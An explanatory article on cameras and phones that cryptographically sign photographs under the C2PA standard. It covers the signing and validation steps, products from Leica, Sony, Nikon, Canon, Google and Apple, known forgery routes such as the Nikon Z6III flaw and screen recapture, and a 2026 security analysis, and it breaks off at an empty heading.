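# Cameras that cryptographically sign photographs at capture

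## How a camera signs a photograph

Some digital cameras and phones attach a digital signature to each picture as they take it. Anyone with the right software can then check what kind of device made the file and whether the file has changed since. Most of these devices follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose leading members include Microsoft, Google and Sony. The signed records are known publicly as Content Credentials. Leica's M11-P, which went on sale in October 2023, was the first camera to make them, and Sony, Nikon, Canon, Fujifilm and Google have since released their own devices.

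Cameras sign photographs because AI image generators now make pictures that look like photographs. Detection software tries to spot the fakes, while signing tries to prove where the real photographs came from. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes this as a move from "reactive deepfake detection to affirmative proof of origin". Google also argues that if only AI images carry a label, people tend to assume that anything without one is real. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) proposed instead separating media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without it. Many genuine photographs lack such proof, including nearly every photograph taken before 2023.

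A signature protects a file's provenance, meaning its recorded origin and editing history. It does not establish whether the picture shows what its caption claims, as C2PA (2025) acknowledges. C2PA's checks cover whether a record is well formed, free of tampering and signed by a party on a known list.

The idea is much older than AI image generators. Gary Friedman, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, set it out in *The trustworthy digital camera* (1993), when the worry was photo editing on personal computers. The patent application of the same month, *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images* (1993), details the design. A chip inside the camera holds a secret key that nobody can read out. For each picture, the camera computes a short fingerprint of the image file, encrypts the fingerprint with the secret key, and saves the result as a second file next to the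 picture. The matching public key is on the camera's nameplate and also serves as the serial number. Friedman wanted a different key in every camera, so that a thief who cracked one would not discredit the rest. He conceded that people would always be able to lie with a photograph through a false perspective or a misleading caption.

### Hashes, keys and certificates

The fingerprint in Friedman's design is a hash. A hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common one, gives 256 bits whether the input is a text message or a 60-megapixel photograph. If a single bit of the file changes, the hash is completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. Version 2.3 of the standard (C2PA, 2026) allows only SHA-256 and two related functions that produce longer hashes.

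A digital signature needs a pair of keys, which are large, mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature for a piece of data, and anyone can then check that the signature matches the data by using the public key. Working out the private key from the public key would take an impractical amount of computing. Friedman described signing as encrypting the hash with the private key, which is roughly how the RSA method works. C2PA also permits elliptic-curve methods, which use the two keys in the same way but with different arithmetic.

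A public key is only a number, and anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop and claim that it belongs to Leica. Checking software therefore relies on a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a recognised authority, that a particular public key belongs to a named maker, product or device. The authority has its own key and certificate, which may come from another authority higher up, and so on to a root that the software already trusts. Web browsers use the same certificate format, X.509, to confirm that a bank's website belongs to the bank.

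### One exposure, step by step

A C2PA camera set to save JPEG files signs each photograph after processing it. The camera first turns the sensor readings into colours, reduces noise, sharpens the image, and compresses it. The signature therefore covers the finished file, not the sensor readings. On a phone, this processing can change the picture considerably. The Pixel 10 labels its ordinary photographs as a "computational capture", as Bray (2025) noted in slides for a conference on photo metadata.

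The camera next computes the hash of the image. It must skip the part of the file that will hold the signed record, because the record cannot contain a hash of itself. C2PA offers two main ways to do this for a still picture. The camera can hash the bytes of the file in order and note which range it skipped, or it can hash the named segments that make up a JPEG, alone or in groups. C2PA prefers hashing by segment for JPEGs, though its worked example of a photograph uses the byte range. Hashing by segment also suits cameras without enough memory to hold the whole file at once.

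The assertions come next. They are separate statements about the picture. One gives details of the camera, another holds a thumbnail, and others can hold the time, the exposure settings or the location. The standard defines 20 types, and camera makers can add their own. The two required assertions are a list of actions, which would include "created" for a new photograph, and the image hash.

The camera gathers these into a claim, which lists each assertion with its hash so that any later substitution can be detected. The signer vouches for assertions listed as "created", but not for those listed as "gathered", which came from somewhere else, such as text the photographer typed in. Cameras have long written GPS coordinates into ordinary photo metadata. The image hash can cover that metadata, so later changes can be detected, but according to C2PA the signer takes no responsibility for the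 coordinates unless they also appear in a created assertion.

Finally the camera signs the claim with its private key. The assertions, the claim and the signature together form the manifest, and the camera writes the manifest into the JPEG. In symbols:

```
h = H(image bytes covered)
A = the assertion that contains h
C = the claim, which contains H(A) and the hashes of the other assertions
s = Sign(private key, C)
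```

In C2PA, the camera signs a claim that contains hashes of the assertions, and one of those assertions contains a hash of the image. Friedman's camera signed the image hash directly, which is simpler but protects only the picture file. C2PA's extra layers let one signature also cover the device, the time and the settings.

### Checking the file

The software that checks a manifest is a validator. It runs three tests:

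- the signature: does s fit the claim C under the public key in the certificate?
- the certificate chain: does the certificate lead back to an authority on the trust list?
- the hashes: does each assertion still have the hash that C gives for it, and do the image bytes in the file still hash to h?

A toy example with small numbers helps show why all three are necessary. Take a picture of four pixels, with brightness values 52, 118, 203 and 90. Let the hash function multiply them by 1, 2, 3 and 4, add the results, and keep the remainder after division by 97. The sum is 52 + 236 + 609 + 360 = 1257, and the remainder is 93, so h = 93. Let the claim contain only h. For the signature, use RSA with a public key of 7, a private key of 103 and a modulus of 143. The camera raises 93 to the power 103 and divides by 143, and the remainder, 37, is the signature. A validator raises 37 to the power 7,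 divides by 143, and gets a remainder of 93, which matches h.

If someone brightens the third pixel from 203 to 204, the sum becomes 1260 and the remainder becomes 96. The file still holds h = 93 with a valid signature on it, but the picture now hashes to 96, so the check fails.

The forger might then change the stored 93 to 96. The picture and the claim now match, but the signature still works out to 93, so the signature test fails instead. Creating a valid signature for 96 would require the number 103, which never leaves the camera. The forger's remaining option is to sign the doctored picture with their own key pair. The hash and signature tests then pass, but the certificate test fails because no authority on the list has vouched for the key.

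The key and the hash in this toy example are both far too weak for real use. Anyone can factor 143 into 11 and 13 and recover the private key, which is why C2PA requires RSA keys of at least 2048 bits. Adding 2 to the first pixel and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the hash at 93. Functions such as SHA-256 are designed to make it infeasible to find such changes.

A pass in verification means that somebody with access to a certified key signed exactly these bytes, and that the bytes have not changed since. It does not show that the scene in front of the lens was real or that the caption is right. Canon (2026) also warns that its cameras take the time of capture from their internal clock, which may not match the true time. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that a reader who does not trust the signer gains little from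 a valid signature.

The test can only pass or fail, so a failure doesn't show what kind of change was made. A website that recompresses a photograph to save space breaks the match, and so does a forger who swaps a face. C2PA notes that accidental changes also break the link.

Another weak point, which Friedman recognized in 1993, is that someone could distribute a counterfeit checking program that always reports a match. His remedy, which still works, is to run the program on a picture that you know has been altered and check whether it reports a mismatch.

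### Who decides which signatures count

The certificate test is only as reliable as the trust list it uses. For the first years, C2PA used an interim list to decide which signatures its public Verify website would show as trusted. It froze that list on 1 January 2026. Certificates already on the list remain usable until they expire, and pictures signed while they were valid still pass, though only against what C2PA calls the legacy trust model. The official list that replaces it includes certificate authorities that meet a public set of rules. C2PA made its own list instead of using the one browsers use or the one Adobe keeps for signed documents, because it decided that vouching for the origin of media was different enough to need a separate list.

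The official list is part of a wider conformance programme for the products that create manifests, the validators that read them, and the authorities that issue certificates. According to *C2PA conformance program*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative (a group Adobe co-founded to promote the standard), a camera maker that applies has to sign a legal agreement and submit diagrams and documents showing how its product generates keys, where it stores them and what stops people from misusing them. Approved products appear on a public list.

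Each camera or app in the programme has an assurance level, currently either 1 or 2. The certificate seller SSL.com explains in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that Level 1 leaves makers more freedom, while Level 2 requires stricter, hardware-backed controls. The certificate authority writes the level into the signing certificate, so a validator can read it from the photograph. This level can be lower than the product's maximum because the authority considers both the product's design and the state of the particular device when it issues the certificate.

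How far the levels can be trusted depends on who checks the products. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk from May of that year, reports that in the first phase makers only have to assert that they meet the requirements, because proper audits would have delayed the launch. But C2PA tells the public that an administering authority vets the products. Both can be true if vetting means reading the maker's paperwork and asking questions about it, which seems to be how the application process works. If so, Level 2 is some evidence of a sound design, but it doesn't show that an outside laboratory has tried and failed to extract the key.

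Young and colleagues argue that signing on a conventional offline device, such as an ordinary camera, cannot give high-confidence results, and that devices need a secure enclave, an isolated area of the hardware that the rest of the system cannot read. By their argument, the most important thing to know about any of these cameras is where it stores its private key. This criticism comes from inside the project, since Microsoft co-founded C2PA.

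### The cameras and phones on sale

Leica stores the signing key in a dedicated secure chip. In an interview for the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Content Credentials arrives in the SL3-S camera*, Nico Köhler, Leica's head of product experience, said that the first version ran only in software and took nearly a minute to sign a picture, and that engineers cut this to under a second. Each M11-P and SL3-S receives its own certificate from Germany's federal printing house on the production line, and stores it in the chip with the private key. Because Leica requires this chip, older models can't gain the feature through an update. The SL3, released in March 2024, came out without it. Leica told PetaPixel, in *Why Leica’s SL3 Doesn’t Support Content Authenticity*, that signing through firmware was possible but fell short of its own standard.

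Sony and Nikon added signing through firmware, PetaPixel reported, so the key has to be kept in whatever storage the camera already had. How well that storage is protected depends on the model. Sony also charges $24.99 a year for a signing licence, which covers still pictures in JPEG and Sony's raw format, according to the December 2026 terms of its *Camera Authenticity Solution*. Photographers can also get web pages that show clients the results of Sony's checks, including a check for a three-dimensional subject. One report a month is free, 30 cost $7.99, and a larger number costs $19.99.

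Nikon added signing to the Z6III with firmware 2.00 on 27 August 2025. The owner registers with Nikon Imaging Cloud, requests a certificate and loads it onto the camera. According to Nikon (2025), the function restricts certain kinds of shooting, and pictures edited in the camera do not get a signed record. Nikon suspended the service soon after the launch, when a security flaw was discovered.

Canon began offering photo signing in May 2026 on the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, at first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It aims the feature at news organisations and charges for activation, but its announcement doesn't give a price.

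Google's Pixel 10 has the strongest protections, at least on paper. The phone generates each signing key inside its Titan M2 security chip, which is independently certified to resist key extraction. Before issuing a certificate, Google's authority checks that the request comes from the real camera app on a genuine phone that started up securely. The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Google both makes the phone and runs the authority that certifies it.

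The Pixel also differs from the Leica by signing only one photograph with each key. All signed pictures from one Leica carry the same device certificate, so anyone can tell that they came from one camera. A press photographer may welcome that, but it could be dangerous for someone who posts family pictures under their own name and pictures of a protest anonymously. Lynch and Hanna give this danger as the reason for the Pixel's single-use keys. Bray found that the Pixel's record names the device only as "Pixel camera" and that the owner cannot turn signing off.

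| Maker and models | Date | Where the private key sits | How signing starts | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leica M11-P, SL3-S | October 2023; early 2025 | Dedicated secure chip | Built in, with a factory certificate | Part of the camera |
| Sony Alpha and Cinema Line models | Terms as of December 2026 | Storage already in the camera | Owner buys and installs a licence | $24.99 a year |
| Nikon Z6III | August 2025, suspended soon after | Storage already in the camera | Owner requests and loads a certificate | None in the announcement |
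| Canon EOS R1, EOS R5 Mark II | May 2026 | No details in the announcement | Paid activation | No figure in the announcement |
| Google Pixel 10 | 2025 | Titan M2 security chip | Automatic for every JPEG | Part of the phone |

Buyers' guides are an unreliable source for these details. Oakley (2026) writes in *These are the best C2PA cameras that add Content Credentials* that basic signing comes with the purchase of a Sony camera, but Sony states that owners need the licence to capture signed pictures at all. The guide does add some models to the table: Leica's M11-D, Q3 Monochrom and SL3-P, and several Fujifilm cameras with free signing, including the X-T50 and the GFX100S II. From early 2025, Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones instead attached Content Credentials to pictures that the phone's AI tools had altered.

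## Whether the signed picture came from a real scene

A valid signature shows only that someone used a certified key to sign some data, which need not have come from light falling on the camera's sensor. A forger can get a valid signature on a false picture by stealing a key, getting a genuine camera to sign data its sensor never recorded, or using the camera to photograph a fake scene.

According to *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025), the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras, breaking the picture verification systems both companies sold before C2PA existed. ElcomSoft announced the Canon break in November 2010 and the Nikon break in April 2011. Dedicated chips such as those in the Leica and the Pixel guard against this kind of theft, but not against forgeries that don't require the key.

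### The Nikon Z6III

Within days of Nikon's August 2025 firmware release, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the Z6III would sign pictures it had not taken. The fault was in its multiple-exposure mode, which blends several frames into one. The mode can use an existing raw file as its base image, and the camera did not check whether that file was authentic, as zsystemuser's *Content Inauthentication* explains. The camera would therefore sign a blend made from an unsigned base image.

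Horshack made his demonstration picture, the words "Hacked by Horshack!", in Photoshop. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reports that the signing camera had captured no meaningful part of the picture, yet it passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker. The key and certificate were genuine and the bytes had not changed since the camera signed them, so Horshack had not broken any cryptography.

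He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed image was an exact digital copy of it, not a photograph of a screen, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* points out. It would therefore have had none of the marks that photographing a screen can leave, such as a visible pixel grid.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. New users could no longer get certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until it next connected to Nikon's cloud, which removed the certificate. Later that month Nikon emailed users that it was revoking every certificate issued since the launch. Honest photographers lost their proof of provenance too, because their pictures depended on the same certificates. Common validators did not check for revocation by default, so it had less effect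 than it should have.

Nikon seems to have foreseen part of the danger, because the firmware already did not attach signed records to pictures edited in the camera. Building a multiple exposure on an old file is much the same as editing a picture. PetaPixel suggested that the camera could either reject unsigned base images or stop signing multiple exposures. The second option looks safer, since the camera would not have to check the base image, and photographers would lose little. zsystemuser argues that authentication has to be completely secure against such edge cases. That is hard to achieve in a camera with so many shooting modes, but a maker can at least disable signing in any mode that reads an image from the memory card.

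Nikon promised to announce when the service would resume. It was still disabled on 25 August 2026, almost a year after the launch, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon released another update for the camera on 14 October. The first changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) are support for Bluetooth remote controls and for focus limits on some lenses.

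### Between the sensor and the signature

A compromised operating system on a phone can alter a picture before it is signed, so a false image can get a valid signature even when the key stays in secure hardware. Apple (2026) names this as one of two weaknesses in any system that signs at the end of processing. The other is that someone can inject false pixel data into the connection that carries the picture from the sensor.

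Jang explains that nearly all phones and cameras send pixels from the sensor to the main processor over a standard link whose usual form has no encryption and doesn't let the processor confirm where the data came from. Someone who can open the device and attach hardware to the link can feed in generated video. The processor treats it as the camera's own output, and a signing app then signs it. Jang calls the result "garbage in, gospel out". The necessary hardware is sold openly, though Jang gives no example of anyone using it to pass off a signed fake. Most hoaxers wouldn't go to this much trouble, but an intelligence service or a serious fraudster might.

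The secure enclave that Young and colleagues recommend protects the signing key. But unless the device also protects the data path from the sensor to the enclave, the enclave may sign a picture that the camera didn't take.

### Photographing a screen

Screen recapture takes little skill. The forger displays a false picture on a monitor, or prints it, and photographs it with a signing camera. The resulting signature is valid because the key is safe, the sensor recorded the light that reached it, and nobody has tampered with the file. No improvement to the cryptography can prevent this, since the camera has worked as designed.

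Sony tries to detect recapture by recording depth information as the photo is taken, which helps to show whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. If a forger photographs a monitor half a metre from the lens, and the monitor shows a man standing several metres in front of a house, the depth measurements will place both the man and the house on a flat surface half a metre away.

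Readers of Sony's web reports are therefore relying on Sony's analysis as well as on the camera's signature.

Sony gives no error rates where it describes the check, so its results are hard to interpret and a warning can't be treated as proof of fraud. Some real subjects are flat, such as a document or a mural, and a distant skyline may be too far away for useful depth measurements. Even a fairly accurate check could raise many false alarms. In a made-up example, a picture desk receives 1,000 photographs, 10 of them recaptures. If the check catches 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags 2% of the real scenes, the desk gets 9 correct warnings and about 20 false ones.

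A forger can also fake a scene with solid objects or actors, and those have depth.

### Apple Reference Image

In September 2026 Apple introduced Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max. It does not use C2PA, and the sensor itself creates the first signature. For now the mode works only with the main camera. Apple launched it with restrictions in China and the EU, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026).

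If the sensor signs its data, the signature no longer matches once processing changes that data to make a viewable picture. Other makers sign the finished picture instead, which leaves everything before that point unprotected. In Apple's system, the phone makes a signed "digital negative", and Apple's servers later convert it into a viewable picture and sign that.

To make the negative, the phone restarts the sensor in a special mode. The sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, and its own firmware cannot change that data. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generated its private key on the factory line and never releases it. The Secure Enclave, the phone's isolated security processor, separately signs details that come from outside the sensor, such as the digital zoom and the focal length.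 These details cannot alter the pixels. Apple also records at the factory which sensor belongs with which Secure Enclave, so its servers can check that both signatures came from one phone.

Apple uses signed tokens from its timestamp service, rather than the phone's clock, to establish when a picture was taken. The phone fetches a token about every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. Suppose it receives a token at 14:00, the owner takes a picture, and the phone receives another token at 14:09. The file contains the 14:00 token, so it can't have been created before then, and the second token shows that the picture existed by 14:09. The owner must have taken the picture within those nine minutes, though nothing shows exactly when.

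If the same phone had lost its connection just after 14:00 and regained it at 20:30, the window would be six and a half hours. Going offline makes the claim less precise but not false. *«Apple Reference Image»* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that when Apple cannot verify the earlier token, it uses 31 March 2026 as the lower bound, because the feature did not exist before then.

The negative can stay on the phone indefinitely. If the owner chooses to develop it, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff cannot see the data they process. The servers check the signatures and the pairing of the sensor and Secure Enclave. A neural network then scores whether the data have the physical properties of real sensor output. The servers turn the negative into a JPEG only after these checks. They use basic processing, and Rechsteiner expects the result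 to look duller than an ordinary iPhone photo. Apple publishes the server software so that outsiders can check that it does not alter the scene.

Apple signs the finished picture with both RSA and ML-DSA, a newer method that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. The owner gets a normal photo, which they can edit freely, and a fixed reference image to compare it with.

#### Anonymity and revocation

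Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so an outsider cannot tell whether two of them came from the same phone. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, wrote that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but one of Apple's core requirements is that it cannot. This privacy protection starts only when the owner develops the picture. A commenter on Schneier's post quoted a warning on Apple's support page that an undeveloped file may include the phone's serial number and parts of the scene outside the zoomed frame.

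Apple can revoke a single picture or everything from one sensor, whereas Nikon's response was to cancel the credentials of every early user. To do this, Apple's revocation service keeps a private record of which sensor took which picture, but it never has access to the images. Devices check pictures against a list they have already downloaded, so Apple does not learn which photo someone is viewing.

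The anonymity therefore holds against the public but not fully against Apple, or presumably against a court that could order Apple to hand over the record. Another of Schneier's readers worried that someone could abuse revocation by declaring a journalist's phone compromised, which would discredit all the evidence on it. Apple's design limits what revocation reveals, but Apple still decides whether to revoke.

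#### Apple's case against C2PA

Apple criticizes systems based on C2PA for two main reasons. These systems attach provenance after capture and record edits from then on, so a failure anywhere in the chain can corrupt the record in a way the viewer can't detect. They can also endanger photographers by tying a picture to a particular person or device.

The Nikon case supports the first criticism, since the false picture entered before signing and no validator could detect that. The second criticism is fair for Leica, whose cameras put the same certificate on every picture, but much less so for the Pixel 10, which uses each key only once. Apple avoids the problem by having everyone trust one company, which makes the sensor, runs the servers, signs the pictures and decides what to revoke. Viewing a reference image also requires an Apple device with the 2026 operating systems, although Apple has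 promised viewers for other platforms.

Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS considers Apple's capture method the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality. He has worked on trusted capture tools there for more than a decade and helped write C2PA's guidance on potential harms. Apple briefed him before the launch. He also praises the decision to separate trust in an image from the photographer's identity, and the ability to respond when something goes wrong. The system works offline and does not collect location data, which matters to people photographing abuses.

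Gregory's main technical question is whether Apple checks for screen recapture (photographing an image on a screen), as specialist capture apps have done for some years. Apple's paper does not specify. Developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised the same problem, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). The neural network's score may not help much because, as Gregory describes it, the score measures whether the data look like the output of Apple's sensors, and a photograph of a monitor also comes from those sensors.

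Apple doesn't disclose how this score works, which Gregory finds defensible because disclosure would help forgers. But Apple also keeps a running score for each sensor, and if a series of pictures drifts too far from what the hardware should produce, Apple can revoke them all. A false alarm could then discredit a photographer's genuine work, and because the test is secret, the photographer would have little information with which to dispute the result.

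### Signing Right Away

Apple's first criticism is about when a device signs, and C2PA allows a device to protect its sensor. Yejun Jang's *Signing Right Away*, published eleven months before Apple's paper, proposes a secure path from the sensor to an ordinary C2PA file.

In Jang's design, the sensor and the processor first confirm each other's identity, so that nobody can substitute a false source. The sensor then encrypts the picture data and adds a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the data with a secret key that both ends share. The processor recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two tags differ. A counter in each frame stops anyone from recording a valid frame and sending it again. A part of the processor isolated from the operating system then decrypts the picture, converts it to a JPEG and signs the C2PA manifest. The manifest can record how the device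 protected the capture.

Jang's scheme differs from Apple's mainly in who can check the sensor's part. In Jang's scheme, the sensor produces a message authentication code, which only a holder of the shared key can check, so outsiders have to trust that the phone's processor checked it properly. Apple's sensor produces a digital signature, which Apple's servers can check directly. A flaw in the isolated part of the processor would therefore let a forger sign false pictures under Jang's scheme, while Apple's servers would still require a signature from the sensor. However, Jang's scheme needs no upload to a company's servers, and any C2PA validator can read the result.

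Jang's evidence is limited so far. Jang tested only the protected link, using a prototype with a small Sony camera module, a programmable chip and a Raspberry Pi. Computing the tag for one 1920 by 1232 pixel frame took about ten million clock cycles. Video at 30 frames a second would need 300 million cycles a second, more than the design could manage, and Jang concluded that computing the tags needs dedicated hardware.

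Still photographs are less demanding. At the prototype's rate of about four cycles per pixel, a 24-megapixel picture would take roughly 100 million cycles, or one second on a chip running at 100 MHz. That is slow for sports photography but could be workable.

C2PA signing and the isolated processing are later stages in Jang's plan, although many phone processors already have the parts for them. Jang also cites Truepic, a photo verification company that described a similar system on Qualcomm's phone chips in 2020. Jang promises an "unbreakable" chain from light to file but proposes no test for recapture, so a photo of a monitor would pass through the protected path like any other photo.

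## Keeping and checking the signature after the photo leaves the camera

After a press photographer sends a JPEG to a picture desk, an editor crops it, lightens the shadows and writes a caption. The agency archives the photo and sends it to customers, and a newspaper's website shrinks it to fit the page. News agencies allow all of this, but after any change to the pixels, the photo no longer matches the hash that the camera signed.

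### How edits form a chain

Editing software that supports C2PA keeps the camera's manifest and adds a second one. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), which is version 2.3 of the standard, sets out the steps. The software computes a hash of the edited picture and lists what it did, such as opening the file and cropping it. It also adds an assertion called an ingredient, which points to the camera's manifest and contains a hash of it. The software then signs the new claim with its own private key. Another program can later add a third manifest:

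```
M1 contains h1 = H(picture as shot)           signed by the camera
M2 contains h2 = H(cropped picture), H(M1)    signed by the editing software
M3 contains H(M2) and a note of publication   signed by the archive
```

M3 is an update manifest, which a program uses to add information without changing the picture. It has no image hash of its own and relies on h2.

The toy picture with brightness values 52, 118, 203 and 90 had a hash of 93. If an editor crops off the last pixel, the sum falls to 897 and the new hash is the remainder, 24. M2 contains 24, which a validator can check against the cropped picture. M1 still contains 93, and a validator can confirm from its signature that the camera signed M1 and that M1 has not changed. But nobody can recompute 93 from the three remaining pixels, so only the newest image hash can match the file.

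Readers of an edited picture therefore rely on the editing software for the claims that the cropped picture came from the original and that the list of edits is correct. A thumbnail in the camera's manifest helps because readers can compare it with the published version. Young and colleagues suggest that verification websites show these thumbnails and mark where the picture was edited. The list of edits may also be incomplete, so version 2.3 recommends indicating whether it is complete.

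An editor can also remove an assertion from an earlier manifest, such as a location that would endanger a source. The new claim has to list what the editor removed.

The picture desk is better placed than the public to check the signature, because it receives the file as shot and knows who sent it. C2PA lets validation software keep a private list of certificates that the user has chosen to trust. The list must start empty, and an agency could add the certificates of its own photographers' cameras.

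### Where the record gets lost

The chain continues only if every program that saves the file supports the standard, as blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026) points out. Fotoware, a Norwegian company that sells archive software for pictures and video, announced full support only in September 2026. Its users can now filter out files that have invalid credentials or did not come from a camera.

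A program that doesn't support manifests may drop the manifest when it saves the file, which leaves an ordinary unsigned photograph. It may also change the picture but keep the manifest, which is worse for the photographer because validators then report a mismatch, as they would for a forgery. A screenshot has no manifest because it is a new file made from the pixels on a display.

Social media platforms recompress most of what people upload. The software engineer Sean Goedecke reports that a picture sent as a Facebook message and downloaded again loses its manifest, though this is only one way of sharing pictures on one platform. He adds that a manifest takes up tens or hundreds of kilobytes, which is expensive at the scale of a social network. A 100-kilobyte manifest would increase the size of a 200-kilobyte web picture by half. Goedecke expects that platforms would need regulation to make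 them keep manifests.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, runs a crawler that samples pictures from a list of sites, mostly news outlets, and counts how many have manifests. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 pictures (0.22%) had one on 1 July 2026, up from 0.09% in mid-May. Thirteen passed validation. One had an expired certificate, and one had changed after signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a content delivery network re-encodes a picture.

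No camera maker was among the signers. OpenAI had signed six of the 15 pictures, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's website. Some of Adobe's three may have started as signed camera photographs, since editing software adds its signature after the camera's. The crawl can't show how many pictures once had a manifest and lost it, so the low figure may reflect how few photographers sign their pictures as much as how often websites remove manifests.

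### Getting back to a lost record

C2PA's remedy for a lost manifest is to keep a copy in an online repository and add an invisible watermark to the picture. The watermark slightly alters the pixels to encode a reference to the stored copy, and it can survive recompression. A validator that finds no manifest in the file can read the watermark and fetch the copy. Young and colleagues consider this a promising way to recover records if a secure device made the original manifest. They leave open whether there should be one central collection of repositories or many separate ones.

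The image hash in the recovered manifest still won't match a recompressed copy, so the watermark shows which record belongs to the picture but doesn't prove that nobody has altered a face since. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, also note that C2PA acknowledges attacks that make a different picture match the same looser identifier.

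With Sony's Camera Verify, a photographer uploads a signed picture, Sony checks it and publishes a report of the result on a web page, and the photographer posts the link beside the picture. The link still works if the published file is recompressed or loses its signature record. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony opened these reports to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, having previously offered its authenticity system only to news organisations.

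A report shows that a compatible Sony camera took the picture, when the picture was taken, and who issued the report. It also summarizes the edits. Some items are compulsory, and photographers choose which of the others to display. Sony also issues reports for edited pictures, so a photographer can show how a picture was edited without handing over the original.

However, the link isn't cryptographically tied to the copy in the post. Someone could paste a genuine link beside a different picture, and readers would have to notice the difference by eye. The report is also available only while Sony keeps the page online, whereas any validator can check a manifest that is still in the file.

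### Newsroom trials and routine use

Sony seems to have gone furthest with news organisations. It began field trials in 2023 with testers including the Associated Press. Stout reports that the system has since come into use in news reporting and at international sporting events. Sony added video checks in March 2026, for news organisations only. Agence France-Presse worked with Nikon on trials of Nikon's signing system, but Nikon suspended the service in 2025 and had not restored it by December 2026.

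Reuters, Canon and Starling Lab built a prototype that covered the whole route from camera to publication. Earlier systems had paired the camera with a phone, and photographers in conflict zones had trouble with Wi-Fi connections and drained batteries. In the prototype, special firmware in the Canon camera signed the picture and its metadata directly. Whenever someone at the agency changed the file, whether by correcting a caption or adjusting the picture in Photoshop, Fotoware's archive software automatically notified Starling's software, which added the change to a C2PA manifest.

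The prototype also recorded each change on Hedera, a public ledger, which makes the history hard to rewrite later. The prototype shows that a newsroom can log ordinary edits without extra work for its editors. Starling Lab does not report the number of photographs or the failure rate, so the prototype does not show how reliably this works on a busy day.

Canon's Authenticity Imaging System, launched in May 2026, is a commercial service that does much the same job. It issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps, manages provenance records and lets a newsroom check a picture's history, including edits, when publishing it. Reuters tested the two supported cameras before the launch and found that they could reliably generate authenticated provenance data. As Canon describes it, the test covered the creation of records and doesn't show how many survived to publication. Canon also has an interest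 in reporting good results.

An agency's picture desk can routinely check the signatures on incoming photographs even if the agency's readers never receive a signed one. IPTC's crawl suggests that few signed photographs have reached the public so far, although a sample of 6,845 pictures could easily miss the output of a few large agencies.

### Trusted timestamps

News archives keep photographs for decades, but certificates expire much sooner. Once a certificate has expired, a validator needs a way to tell whether the signature was made before the expiry. The camera's clock can't show this reliably, because anyone can set it to a false time.

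C2PA solves this with a trusted timestamp. After signing, the camera or editing software sends a hash covering the signature to an outside timestamp authority, so the authority never sees the picture. The authority adds the current time, signs the result and sends it back, and the software stores it in the manifest next to the signature. C2PA maintains a separate trust list for these authorities.

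Suppose a camera's certificate is valid only during 2026, and the camera signs a picture and gets a timestamp for it on 10 June. In 2030 a validator can still use the timestamp to confirm that the signature existed while the certificate was valid, so the picture passes. Without the timestamp, it would stop passing on 1 January 2027.

C2PA recommends timestamps but doesn't require them, partly because a camera in the field may have no connection. An agency can add one later in an update manifest. A timestamp added on 12 June proves only that the signature existed by that date.

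### An independent security analysis

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested whether all this provides the security that C2PA promises. Most of the team are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works for the US National Security Agency. Neal Krawetz, who runs the forensics company Hacker Factor, has repeatedly criticized C2PA.

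The team first built a formal model, a mathematical description of the messages that the signer, the timestamp authority and the validator exchange. Researchers analyse such a model by looking for any sequence of messages, including messages an attacker has replaced, in which the validator accepts something the signer never produced. If one exists, the protocol does not guarantee that what the validator accepts came from the signer. The team also ran real files through public validators, including pictures they had taken with a Pixel 10, and reviewed the conformance programme. The full paper by Golaszewski and colleagues analyses version 2.2 of the standard, and their summary extends the findings to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

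According to the study, C2PA claims that validators can detect both tampering with the manifest and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The team considers three more guarantees essential: the signer and the validator should agree on the timestamp, validators that use the same version and trust lists should agree with each other, and a change to any part of the file should be detectable. The team concluded that C2PA provides none of these five guarantees.

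That verdict is harsher than the formal model alone would support. In a talk two months earlier, Golaszewski and Krawetz (2026) said the model showed strong agreement between signer and validator on the assertions, and that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making tampering with them evident. The April study counts all five guarantees as broken because validators can accept a key its owner has already revoked, and anyone with a stolen key can sign anything.

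#### Revoked certificates

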